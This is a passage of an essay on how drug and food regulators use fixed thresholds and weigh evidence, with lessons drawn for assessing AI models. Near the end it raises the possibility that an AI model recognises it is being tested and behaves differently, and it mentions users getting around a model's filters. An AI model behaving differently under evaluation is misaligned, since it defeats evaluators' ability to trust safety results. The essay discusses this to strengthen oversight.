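| 122 | 1.00 | 1.43 | Approval possible, with another trial |
| 611 | 1.00 | 1.17 | No further trial needed |
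| 611 | 1.15 | 1.35 | Approval possible, with another trial |

The first drug fails even though its trial found no added risk. A company whose drug added no risk needed about 122 events for a 90% chance of getting under 1.8, and about 611 for the same chance of getting under 1.3. The 1.3 limit made the trials expensive. If 2% of patients have an event each year, recording 611 events takes about 30,500 patient-years, or 7,600 people for four years. At an assumed $5,000 per patient-year, the trials for one drug would cost about $150 million.

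Three of the best-known trials together enrolled almost 33,000 people. When the FDA replaced the guidance, RAPS's *FDA Revamps Safety Testing for New Type 2 Diabetes* reported that none of the trials that followed it had found an increased risk of heart attacks or other events caused by blocked blood flow. If the guidance was meant only to catch drugs that cause heart attacks, companies spent a great deal and found none. The line may also have discouraged some companies from developing risky compounds, but no trial could show that.

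The trials found benefits that nobody had required companies to look for. In EMPA-REG OUTCOME, published in 2015, 3.7% of patients taking empagliflozin died of heart or circulatory causes, compared with 5.9% on placebo. In the LEADER trial, published in 2016, liraglutide reduced the combined risk of heart attack, stroke and death from such causes by 13%. The FDA later approved both drugs for lowering heart risk in some patients with diabetes. The trials required by the guidance could detect benefit as well as harm, because a trial with enough events to rule out a 30% increase in risk can also detect a reduction of about 15%.

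One trial also found a harm that the line did not cover. Patients on saxagliptin had the same rate of heart attack, stroke and related deaths as those on placebo, with an upper bound of 1.12, below the 1.3 line. But 3.5% of them were hospitalised for heart failure, compared with 2.8% on placebo. Although heart failure was not part of the main measure, assessors saw the increase because the trial also recorded other outcomes. The FDA later added a warning.

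Even the safety concern that prompted the guidance proved weaker than it first appeared. In 2013, after independent researchers re-examined a large trial of rosiglitazone, the FDA concluded that the drug did not raise the risk of heart attack compared with standard treatments, and lifted most of its restrictions on the drug.

In October 2018 the FDA asked its advisers whether each part of the guidance, including both bounds, was still useful. They split almost evenly on whether every new drug should still have to rule out heart risk. In March 2020 the FDA (2020) announced a draft to replace the guidance. The draft recommends a minimum amount of testing instead of asking companies to exclude a particular risk ratio. The minimum includes 4,000 patient-years on the drug in late trials, with enough older patients and patients with heart or kidney disease.

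This is still a fixed line, but it sets how much evidence a company collects, and assessors decide what the evidence means. If 1% of patients had a heart event each year and the comparison group were the same size, 4,000 patient-years on the drug would produce about 80 events across both groups. A drug with an estimated ratio of 1 would then have an upper bound of about 1.55, which would meet the old line for approval but not the stricter one. The FDA accepted less certainty about heart risk in return for cheaper trials that covered more kinds of patient. That was reasonable after a decade of trials with no sign of more heart attacks, though nobody could have known in 2008 that it would be.

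### Two successful trials

A 1962 law requires companies to support a drug's effectiveness with "adequate and well-controlled investigations". For decades the FDA generally read the plural as requiring two successful trials. A trial usually succeeds if the result is statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning that a drug with no effect would produce a difference this large, in either direction, no more than 5% of the time. Half of those accidental results would make the drug look harmful. The chance that a useless drug appears to work is therefore 2.5%, or 1 in 40. If two trials are independent, the chance that both are false successes is

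0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or 1 in 1,600

The second trial makes a large difference when many of the tested drugs do not work. Suppose 1,000 drugs reach late trials, 300 of them work, and each trial has a 90% chance of detecting a working drug.

| Rule | Useless drugs that pass | Working drugs that pass | Working drugs that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trial at 1 in 40 | 17.5 | 270 | 30 |
| Two trials at 1 in 40 each | 0.4 | 243 | 57 |
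| One larger trial at 1 in 1,600 | 0.4 | 270 | 30 |

Requiring two trials screens out nearly all the useless drugs but also rejects another 27 that work. One larger trial with a stricter cut-off screens out more of the useless drugs and rejects fewer that work, and it needs only about 1.9 times as many patients as an ordinary trial. On these figures, the two-trial rule looks wasteful.

The calculation counts only errors due to chance. Suppose a trial also has a 5% chance of a hidden flaw, such as doctors working out who got the drug, that makes any useless drug appear to work. About 35 of the 700 useless drugs would then pass one large trial, however strict its cut-off. About four would pass two trials with unrelated flaws, but if the same flaw affected both trials, about 35 would pass again. The second trial is therefore most valuable when different people run it in a different way. Similarly,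 several AI tests that share a weak set-up provide little more evidence than one.

The figure of 1 in 1,600 also holds only if the company runs just two trials. If it runs five trials of a useless drug, the chance that at least two succeed is about 1 in 170. FDA reviewers can allow for this by asking about the failed trials, but then they are weighing evidence as well as counting successes.

In *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020) converted 12,621 results from 4,977 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register, to *z* scores and found no spike just above the pass mark of 1.96. They had first removed one company that had reported a p-value of exactly 0.05 for 137 of its 150 results, apparently by mistake, because those results would have created a false spike. Goodhart's law would lead one to expect a real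 spike, since a fixed pass mark worth billions of dollars is an obvious target for manipulation, and earlier researchers had found one in academic journals.

They did find a smaller irregularity in late-stage (phase III) trials by smaller drug companies, where the number of results jumped at the pass mark of 1.96 and stayed higher beyond it. This lasting jump suggests that some companies failed to report trials that fell short, since altering results that narrowly missed the mark would produce a spike just above it. The jump was not statistically significant for the ten largest companies, and it did not appear for less important outcomes, on which approval did not depend.

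Companies also reported success far more often in phase III (70.6% of results) than in phase II (45.7%), while universities and other non-commercial sponsors reported it in about 35% of results in both phases. Much of the difference has an innocent explanation, because companies stop developing drugs that do badly in phase II. Adda and colleagues linked each drug's trials across the phases to estimate how much this explained. For the ten largest companies, it accounted for almost all of the 21.9-point rise. For smaller companies, it accounted for less than a third of the 25.8-point rise, leaving 18.4 points unexplained.

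The estimate assumes that a drug's expected *z* score is the same in both phases, after adjusting for the trials' size and other features. If that is wrong, some of the unexplained rise may have an innocent explanation too. But such an explanation would less easily account for why the irregularity appears mainly among smaller companies, which have less reputation to lose. The results are encouraging for bright lines in a field with public registration, inspections and a regulator that can demand the raw data. AI developers face much weaker checks, so a score used to decide whether they can release a model might be less reliable.

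Congress loosened the two-trial rule in 1997 by letting the FDA accept one good trial with *confirmatory evidence*, such as data on how the drug works or results in a related disease. The agency has also approved drugs without two clearly successful trials, including the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. Robert Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 onwards new approvals were most often based on one study.

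In February 2026 the FDA made one pivotal trial, rather than two, its default requirement for approving new drugs. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, and his deputy Vinay Prasad announced the change in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (The Independent, *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals*, 2026). BioSpace's *It's Official* reports that they called the two-trial standard a "dogma" but granted that it had "a powerful theoretical basis" for reducing false positives. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former senior officials raised concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

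FDA gave the details in June in a draft, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), which describes two ways to rely on one trial. A company can combine an adequate trial with strong confirmatory evidence, or a highly persuasive trial with weaker evidence from early research. Assessors consider how the company designed, ran and analysed the trial, as well as the size of the effect. A company can still submit two trials.

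The FDA also removed a passage from an earlier draft about when one trial could equal two, because it might have caused confusion. A company that relies on one trial must always have confirmatory evidence, however good the trial is. In serious settings, such as diseases without a treatment, the agency may accept more uncertainty because rejecting or delaying a drug that works would also harm patients.

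Whether patients will gain depends on how demanding the FDA is about confirmatory evidence. A useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of succeeding in a trial, so a second successful trial cuts the odds that a drug is useless roughly fortyfold. If the confirmatory evidence does the same, little is lost. If assessors accept a plausible account of how the drug works, which most failed drugs also had, the chance of a useless drug getting through rises back towards 1 in 40. Outsiders could count two trials, but they will find it much harder to check whether the confirmatory evidence was good enough.

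### Which lines were easy to live with

The four lines differed most in what happened to a product that failed, and in who could change the line afterwards.

| Line | Result of failing | Who could change it | Time until a major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney Clause, 1958 | Ban | Congress | 38 years, and only for pesticides |
| ICH E14, 2005 | More heart monitoring | Regulators and industry, through the ICH | 10 years |
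| Diabetes guidance, 2008 | No approval, or another trial | The FDA | 11 years |
| Two trials, from 1962 | Usually no approval | Congress, and the FDA within the statute | 35 years |

The QT interval is a flawed proxy, but regulators' use of the E14 line did comparatively little damage because drugs that failed it mainly faced further tests. Much of the harm came from companies that treated the line as a ban and dropped their compounds. The Delaney Clause led to the clearest false alarms. Its test was a poor guide to human risk, at least for saccharin and Red No. 3, and failing it triggered an automatic ban that only Congress could lift.

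California's compute threshold for AI models is also written into a statute, but developers who cross it have to plan and report, so an out-of-date number does limited harm. A law that banned every model above a fixed benchmark score would be closer to the Delaney Clause. Even after learning that the benchmark exaggerated the danger, the legislature might take decades to act, particularly if the banned models lacked users who would campaign for them, as saccharin's users did.

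Much of the benefit of the diabetes and QT lines came from tests that companies would otherwise have skipped. An AI regulator could copy the FDA's 2020 approach and set a minimum trial size without setting a limit on the result. It might require at least 200 novices in each group before a developer could cite a laboratory trial as evidence of safety. Assessors would still have to decide how much extra success was too much.

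Drug regulators loosened their fixed lines after they had learned a great deal about outcomes. They knew which drugs had caused torsade, and they had followed tens of thousands of diabetes patients for years. AI regulators do not yet have a comparable record of outcomes.

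## Weighing evidence in toxicology and drug review

When regulators loosen a fixed line, as they did for heart rhythm and the two-trial rule, someone has to weigh the evidence in cases the line used to settle. Toxicologists call this a *weight-of-evidence* assessment. They have spent decades writing procedures for it, partly so that careful assessors with the same evidence will reach the same answer, and researchers have measured how often assessors agree.

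### Hill's nine viewpoints

In the 1950s the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill and his colleague Richard Doll found that smokers died of lung cancer far more often than non-smokers. Nobody could run an experiment that made people smoke for thirty years, so critics could suggest that something else about smokers caused the disease. In *The Environment and Disease*, Hill (1965) proposed nine things to consider before treating such an association as causal.

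| Viewpoint | Question | One of Hill's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How large is the difference? | Smokers died of lung cancer at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers |
| Consistency | Have different people found it in different ways? | 36 inquiries of two kinds linked smoking to lung cancer |
| Specificity | Is the harm limited to certain people and diseases? | Nickel refiners had extra cancers only of the lung and nose |
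| Temporality | Which came first? | A diet may cause a disease, or early disease may change the diet |
| Gradient | Does more exposure bring more disease? | Lung cancer deaths rose with the number of cigarettes a day |
| Plausibility | Can known biology explain it? | In the 18th century, nobody could explain why chimney sweeps got scrotal cancer |
| Coherence | Does it fit what else is known about the disease? | Smoking and lung cancer had increased over the same generation |
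| Experiment | Does removing the suspected cause help? | A factory reduces the dust in a workshop |
| Analogy | Has something similar done similar harm? | After thalidomide, weaker evidence would be enough against another drug in pregnancy |

Critics found the gradient especially hard to explain away, because any hidden cause would have had to increase with the number of cigarettes smoked. The annual death rate from lung cancer per 1,000 doctors was 0.07 among non-smokers, 0.57 among those who smoked up to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 among those who smoked 15 to 24, and 2.27 among those who smoked 25 or more.

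Hill did not want anyone to use the list as a scorecard. He thought no single viewpoint could settle the question, none was indispensable, and "hard-and-fast rules of evidence" would not help. He also warned against counting repeated results as if each were new evidence. Suppose researchers ask patients having surgery for a perforated ulcer about recent family crises, and compare them with patients having a hernia repaired. The ulcer surgery cannot wait, but a man whose wife has just left him may postpone the hernia operation. The ulcer patients will therefore report more crises even if crises do not cause ulcers, and repeating the study in the same way will give the same result. Hill put more weight on similar results from quite different methods.

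He also thought that the evidence needed for action depends on the action. Slight evidence might justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, because little harm would follow if the suspicion were wrong. Fair evidence would be enough to change a workshop's oil, but only very strong evidence would justify making people give up cigarettes.

### Assemble, weigh, integrate

Hill told assessors what to consider, but not how to record their reasoning so that others could check it. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses food risks for the European Union, has a procedure for this. Its *Guidance on the use of the weight of evidence approach* (Hardy, Benford and colleagues, 2017) divides the work into three steps, which EFSA's scientists must document in every assessment.

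Assessors first *assemble* the evidence. They search for it, choose what to include, and group similar items into *lines of evidence*, such as animal studies and human studies. They also list any potentially relevant evidence they left out.

They then weigh each item separately for reliability and relevance. *Reliability* is how correct the information is, taking into account both bias and random error. *Relevance* is how much the information would help to answer the question if it were perfectly reliable. In the invented virology case, a quiz with 2,500 questions would reliably measure how well the model does at quizzes, but would be only moderately relevant to a novice in a laboratory. A trial with 20 novices in each group would be highly relevant but unreliable. If an assessor rated both as "medium quality", readers could not tell that more participants would greatly improve the trial,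 while more questions would hardly improve the quiz.

Finally, assessors *integrate* the evidence, taking account of its *consistency*, or how compatible the different items are. A well-defined question has one correct answer, so differences in reliability or relevance should explain conflicting results. Assessors must look for that explanation and may not simply declare the odd result unreliable. If they cannot find one, the conflict makes their conclusion more uncertain.

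Assessors can pool two lines of evidence when each could answer the question alone, as with two trials of the same effect. The risk from a chemical in food depends on both how toxic it is and how much of it people eat, so neither kind of data is enough alone, and averaging them would be a mistake. The average could rate a deadly chemical that nobody eats as moderately risky, even though it poses no risk through food. Averaging a score for an AI model's ability with a score for its filters would be the same mistake.

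Under the guidance, assessors can combine evidence using anything from expert discussion to meta-analysis, though Hardy and colleagues generally prefer quantitative methods where the data allow them. Assessors should conclude by giving the range of possible answers and the probability of each. If they cannot quantify the probabilities at all, each could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and they should ask whether the evidence supports any conclusion. They should reduce the range to a single answer only if decision-makers have agreed how much support is enough, because setting that threshold is a judgement about acceptable risk rather than science.

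Hardy and colleagues also suggest leaving out one line of evidence at a time to see whether the conclusion changes. In the invented virology case, the formula with weights A gave a total of 53.7, which was enough to require safeguards. Without the red team's report, and with the other weights scaled up to compensate, the total would be 44.6. A developer who objected to the decision would know that it depended on the red team's report.

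### Replacing a two-year rat study

Drug regulators have also weighed evidence in this way to assess cancer risk. If patients will take a drug for six months or more, the company normally has to test it on rats for two years and also on mice. In August 2022, the regulators in the ICH, which issued the heart-rhythm guideline, agreed that a judgement based on weighing the evidence could sometimes replace the rat study.

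The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline S1B(R1) on testing for carcinogenicity of pharmaceuticals* (2022) lists six factors for a company to assess. The company then concludes that the drug is likely to cause cancer in people, that it is unlikely to, or that the risk is uncertain. It needs the rat study only if the risk is uncertain, because the study would add nothing useful in the other two cases.

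The guideline includes worked cases. The table compares two drugs that each acted on a new biological target, so companies could not learn from earlier drugs of the same kind. "Exposure" is the amount of drug in the animals' bodies relative to the amount in patients'.

| Factor | Drug for allergic inflammation | Kinase inhibitor |
|---|---|---|
| Biology of the target | No known role in cancer, and mice bred without the target stayed healthy for a year | Blocking the target stops damaged cells from dying, which could help tumours grow |
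| Effects on other targets | At least 300 times weaker on related receptors | None described |
| Tissue changes in long animal studies | No abnormal cell growth at 54 times human exposure | Kidney changes in rats from 14 times human exposure, and in monkeys at 12 times |
| Hormones | No effect | Enlarged adrenal glands in rats |
| Damage to genes | None | None |
| Immune system | No effect | Weaker immune response in monkeys |
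| **Conclusion** | **Unlikely to cause cancer** | **Uncertain, so run the rat study** |
| **What the rat study found** | **No tumours due to the drug** | **Pituitary tumours in both sexes** |

For the allergy drug, the high exposure in rats did much to make up for the lack of earlier drugs. The rats had 54 times as much drug in their bodies as patients and showed no abnormal growth after six months, so tumours at the normal dose seemed very unlikely. The kinase inhibitor did not damage genes, but other concerns remained. Nobody had shown whether the changes in the rats' kidneys, stomachs and adrenal glands would also happen in people.

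The factors have no fixed weights, because their importance varies from drug to drug. A company can run extra experiments to resolve a specific concern, for example by showing that a hormone change in rats does not occur in patients. The burden of proof stays with the company. It should consult the regulator if it wants to skip the rat study, but it can run the study without asking. It will usually still need a mouse study, so the judgement replaces only one of two animal tests.

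### How often regulators and companies agreed

Researchers had found the main warning signs by reviewing old drugs. Among 182 drugs, the absence of three signs correctly predicted a tumour-free rat study 82% of the time. Regulators then wanted to know whether people could make such predictions in advance, and ICH announced beforehand that it would compare the predictions with the results.

*ICH S1 prospective evaluation study* (Bourcier, McGovern and colleagues, 2024) describes written assessments that 25 companies submitted between 2013 and 2017 for 49 drugs whose rat studies had not finished. Of these, 45 were usable. Regulators from the EU, the United States and Japan, later joined by Canada and Switzerland, reviewed the files independently, without knowing the company or the drug. When the rat studies ended, the regulators judged the results before looking back at the predictions.

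| Outcome | Drugs |
|---|---|
| Company said a rat study would add nothing because human risk was low | 31 |
| At least one regulator agreed | 24 |
| Every regulator agreed | 12 |
| Every regulator disagreed | 7 |

If companies had skipped the rat study only when every regulator agreed, they would have avoided 12 of the 45 studies, or 27%. Companies were much more willing than regulators to skip the study. Some of this gap comes from poor paperwork, which a company could have corrected in a real application. The figures may not be typical, because companies chose which drugs to submit and the organisers had particularly asked for drugs that might not need the rat study.

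The regulators agreed unanimously on 28 of the 45 drugs, or 62%. That figure may overstate their agreement, because for eight early cases they recorded a single category whether or not they all agreed, and all eight count as unanimous. In the other 37 cases they were unanimous on 20, or 54%. Unanimity is a demanding standard for four or five agencies, and most of the splits were between "uncertain" and "low risk" rather than between opposite conclusions. Still, a company with a borderline drug could not reliably predict whether every agency would let it skip the study.

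The predictions of safety were mostly accurate. For 12 drugs, the company and at least one regulator had predicted no tumours in rats or people, and 11 of the rat studies had negative or ambiguous results. The twelfth drug caused uterine cancer in rats at exposures not far above those in patients. The six-month study had already shown that the rats' wombs were much heavier than normal, but neither the company nor any of the five agencies that read the same file had recognised this as a warning.

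Predictions of harm were less accurate. For another 12 drugs, the company and at least one regulator expected tumours in rats through a process that does not occur in people. Only four of those drugs clearly caused tumours, and the tumours were sometimes not the ones expected. None of the results changed the view that the risk to people was low.

The rat results contradicted the judgement of low human risk for one drug in 24. That is about 4%, but with so few drugs the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1% to 21%. The study supports skipping some rat studies, especially as rats are an imperfect guide to people, but it could not show that serious misses will be rare.

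### Rating the studies themselves

Assessors can also disagree at an earlier stage, over whether a study is good enough to use. European regulators have long rated studies with a method that Klimisch and colleagues published in 1997. It has four categories: reliable without restrictions, reliable with restrictions, not reliable, and not assignable, for studies whose reports leave out too much to judge. Regulators generally rely on studies in the first two categories.

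Critics complained that the Klimisch method gave assessors too little guidance, so other researchers developed a more detailed one called CRED. In *Criteria for Reporting and Evaluating ecotoxicity Data (CRED)*, Kase, Korkaric and colleagues (2016) compared the two in a *ring test*, in which many people independently assess the same material. They recruited 75 assessors from 12 countries, working for regulators, consultancies and industry, to rate eight studies of how chemicals affect aquatic plants and animals. Assessors rated two of the studies with the Klimisch method and later two others with a draft of CRED, though some took part in only one round. The draft had 19 criteria for reliability and 11 for relevance.

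| | Klimisch | CRED |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ratings | 121 | 104 |
| Reliable, with or without restrictions | 53% | 26% |
| Not reliable | 42% | 54% |
| Not assignable | 6% | 20% |
| Consistency on reliability | 45% | 56% |
| Consistency on relevance | 36% | 43% |

To measure consistency, the researchers excluded "not assignable" ratings, took the share of assessors who chose the most popular of the three remaining categories, and subtracted the average share for the other two. The result is 100% if everyone agrees and zero if assessors split evenly. A score of 45% means that about 63% of assessors chose the most popular category. The better method's 56% means that about 71% did, so nearly three in ten assessors who reached a verdict on a study's reliability still disagreed with the most common one.

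The improvement could also be due to chance. With only eight studies, the 11-point difference has a standard error of about 8 points if the two sets of results are independent. The researchers call it only a trend, and they were testing a method they wanted to promote. Leaving out "not assignable" may make CRED look better than it is, since four of the ten people who used CRED on one of the fish studies chose that category.

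There is better evidence that a checklist helps people notice faults. In one of the studies they assessed, researchers had exposed algae to more insecticide than could dissolve in the water. Only one of the 17 assessors using the Klimisch method mentioned this, and that person still rated the study "reliable with restrictions". Six assessors using CRED rated the study unreliable, and nearly all of them gave this as a reason.

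Two of the eight documents described the same experiment, one as an industry laboratory's report and the other as a journal article. The report followed Good Laboratory Practice, a quality system for running and recording tests. Assessors using the Klimisch method rated the report more highly than the article, and none called the report unreliable. Of the 19 assessors using the CRED method, 12 called the report unreliable, and the two documents got similar ratings. Assessors of AI models could be misled in the same way by a polished report on a badly designed test.

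CRED, a set of criteria for evaluating ecotoxicity studies, still required judgement. One assessor rejected a study that met 90% of the criteria, and another accepted one that met only 47%, because a single serious flaw can matter more than many small ones. CRED also improved assessors' confidence more than their agreement. The share who felt confident or very confident in their reliability ratings rose from 60% to 80%. A regulator should therefore check assessors' agreement as well as their confidence.

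### Why two agencies disagreed about glyphosate

Glyphosate is the active ingredient in Roundup and one of the world's most widely used weedkillers. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, concluded that it was "probably carcinogenic". Later that year the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) found it "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans", as Reuters' *Scientists take sides* (2016) recounts. According to EFSA's *Glyphosate* (2015), the European Commission would use EFSA's conclusion to decide whether glyphosate could stay on the EU's list of approved substances.

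At the time, many people attributed the split to the agencies answering different questions. A *hazard* is something that could cause harm at some level of exposure, while *risk* is how likely harm is at the levels people actually experience. A chemical that causes cancer only at 1,000 times the usual dose is a hazard but poses little risk. Lincoln Daily News quoted a toxicologist, Peter Jenkinson, as saying that the two opinions were therefore "not directly comparable". He added that IARC had also considered weedkiller products, which contain other ingredients, while EFSA had assessed glyphosate alone.

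In these terms, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 pose the same hazard but different risks. But the distinction does not explain the glyphosate dispute, because EFSA's conclusion was itself about hazard. *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent*, which reports on a workshop that examined the case, also found that neither the agencies' different mandates nor the other ingredients were main reasons for the split.

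IARC and the EU had somewhat different evidence on glyphosate. *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity*, which defends the EU's assessment, reports that both used the same published studies of people. For animal evidence, IARC relied on other agencies' summaries of industry studies, while the EU had the full reports and data from more studies.

But IARC and the EU's assessors also reached different conclusions from the human studies of glyphosate they shared. IARC classed these as "limited evidence" of cancer, meaning that the association is credible but chance or bias might explain it. The EU's assessors thought the results were too contradictory to meet even that standard. In *Differences in the carcinogenic evaluation of glyphosate*, Portier, Armstrong and a large group of other scientists sided with IARC and argued that serious flaws in the EU's evaluation had led it to misjudge the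 hazard.

The workshop traced most of the agencies' disagreement to how they weighed the animal studies, particularly their choice of statistical test. Suppose toxicologists give four groups of 50 mice different doses of a chemical.

| Dose | None | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mice with a tumour | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

A *trend test* asks whether tumours become more common as the dose rises. Here the one-sided p-value is about 0.02, which is significant at the usual 5% level. A *pairwise test* compares one dosed group with the undosed mice. For the highest dose the p-value is about 0.06, which is not significant. An assessor who accepts a significant result on either test counts this study as evidence of cancer, while one who requires both does not.

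IARC gave weight to positive trends. EFSA and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) discounted some of them, partly because the pairwise tests were not significant. Yet under the EPA's own guidelines, a significant result in either a trend test or a pairwise test is enough to rule out chance, and requiring both makes assessors more likely to miss a real effect.

The EU's assessors also had doubts because the positive results did not recur consistently across studies or between male and female animals, and appeared only at very high doses. Toxicologists look for many kinds of tumour. If they test 20 kinds in each sex, they make 40 comparisons, and chance alone could produce about two significant results. One positive trend is therefore weak evidence, but a strict test on small groups will miss real effects. Assessors have to decide whether false positives or missed effects worry them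 more, and that decision is much easier to trust if they make it before seeing the data.

### Aducanumab

The FDA was under heavy pressure when it decided whether to approve aducanumab, Biogen's treatment for Alzheimer's disease. Patients had no drug that slowed the disease, and their organisations campaigned for this one. Assessors faced little pressure over the rat studies and the ring test, because nobody's treatment depended on the answer.

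FDA reviewers summarise such decisions in a *benefit-risk framework*, a table with rows for the disease, the existing treatments, the drug's benefits, and its risks and how doctors could manage them. In each row, reviewers record the evidence and its uncertainties in one column, and their conclusions and reasons in the other. The framework has no weights or pass mark, and reviewers then explain the overall decision in words.

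Biogen had stopped both of its large trials in March 2019, when an early analysis suggested they would fail. With more complete data, one trial showed that patients on the high dose declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In the other, high-dose patients did slightly worse than those on placebo. About four in ten high-dose patients had swelling or small bleeds in the brain, mostly without symptoms.

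A success and a failure together are much weaker evidence that a drug works than a success alone. Suppose, as in the earlier example of two-trial approval, that a working drug succeeds in 90% of trials and a useless one in 2.5%. The success raises the odds that the drug works 36-fold, but the failure divides them by almost ten, so together they raise the odds less than fourfold. A drug that began with a 10% chance of working would end with about a 29% chance.

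In November 2020, the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the successful trial, taken alone, was strong evidence that the drug worked. One said yes, eight said no and two were uncertain. The agency then asked whether that trial could be the primary evidence of effectiveness in light of the other evidence. None said yes, ten said no and one was uncertain. The FDA's own statistical reviewer also thought the evidence inadequate.

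The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021, but on a different basis, *accelerated approval*, which allows a drug onto the market if it improves a proxy that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The proxy was amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and aducanumab clearly removed it. The FDA had not asked its advisers about this route, and three of them resigned. That December, European regulators' scientific committee recommended refusing the drug after reviewing the same trials.

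The FDA had a serious argument for approving aducanumab, since Alzheimer's disease is fatal and the law permits accelerated approval. The argument gained support when lecanemab, a later drug that also removes amyloid, modestly slowed decline in a large trial. But accelerated approval required Biogen to confirm aducanumab's benefit in another trial. The company abandoned both the drug and that trial in 2024, citing its business priorities, so nobody knows whether aducanumab helped patients.

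The framework did not stop the FDA from changing its reasons after the first ones failed to persuade its advisers. Critics accused Anthropic of something similar when it reinterpreted its threshold for novel weapons. But the FDA's advisers had voted in public and its reviewers' disagreements were on record, so doctors, insurers and Congress could see how weak the support for the decision was. The written dissent did not prevent the decision, but it limited how much others relied on it. Medicare, the public health insurer, later restricted coverage mostly to patients in clinical trials.

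### What carries over to AI

A finding that a drug is unlikely to cause cancer can last for decades because the chemical stays the same after its assessment. AI models do change, so a similar finding about a model needs an expiry date, and assessors should repeat the work after any large change.

Chemicals also have doses, so toxicologists can test the allergy drug at 54 times human exposure and be reassured by a clean result. AI testers can do something loosely similar by giving a model more attempts, more computing power or extra training on the dangerous task. But toxicology's standard safety margins can't simply be copied, because nobody knows how much extra effort is equivalent to a 54-fold margin, or whether somebody will soon find a better method.

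Unlike a rat in a cancer study, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested. Evaluators who get a reassuring result therefore need to check whether the model behaved differently because it recognised the test, which toxicologists don't need to do with rats.

The biggest difference from AI assessment is that toxicologists have a record of outcomes. They took their warning signs from hundreds of old drugs, then tested their predictions against 45 new rat studies. AI assessors could copy that design for trials with novices. Developers would predict each result before the trial ended, and several national institutes would review the predictions without knowing whose model it was. At $2 million a trial, 45 trials would cost $90 million, so it would be cheaper to start with questions such as whether users will break a model's filters within a month. Until a similar record exists for AI, regulators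 have little basis for following drug regulators in letting a set of favourable factors replace a direct test.

Assessors can adopt several practices without that record. They can write down in advance which results would count as dangerous and which statistical tests they will use. The glyphosate dispute shows how much that choice can affect the conclusion, and developers have a stronger interest in the outcome than IARC or EFSA did. Assessors can also rate the reliability and relevance of each test separately before combining the results. Most participants in the ring test took less than an hour per study to do this with either method, so it would add little time to a model assessment.

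The practice of recording dissent is also worth copying. A developer could publish how each member of its panel voted and why any members dissented. Dissent is most useful when someone outside the company can act on it, as Medicare did with aducanumab.

Drug regulators also keep monitoring drugs after approval, because some harms are too rare to appear in trials. AI developers can monitor models that run on their own servers for attempted misuse and ways around the safeguards, and can withdraw a model if they find a serious problem. Monitoring is less dependable when the first visible harm might be a mass-casualty attack. It offers very little protection once anyone can download a model's weights, because the developer cannot see what people do with their copies or take them back. Regulators should therefore want stronger evidence before a developer releases a downloadable model than before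 it releases one it can switch off.
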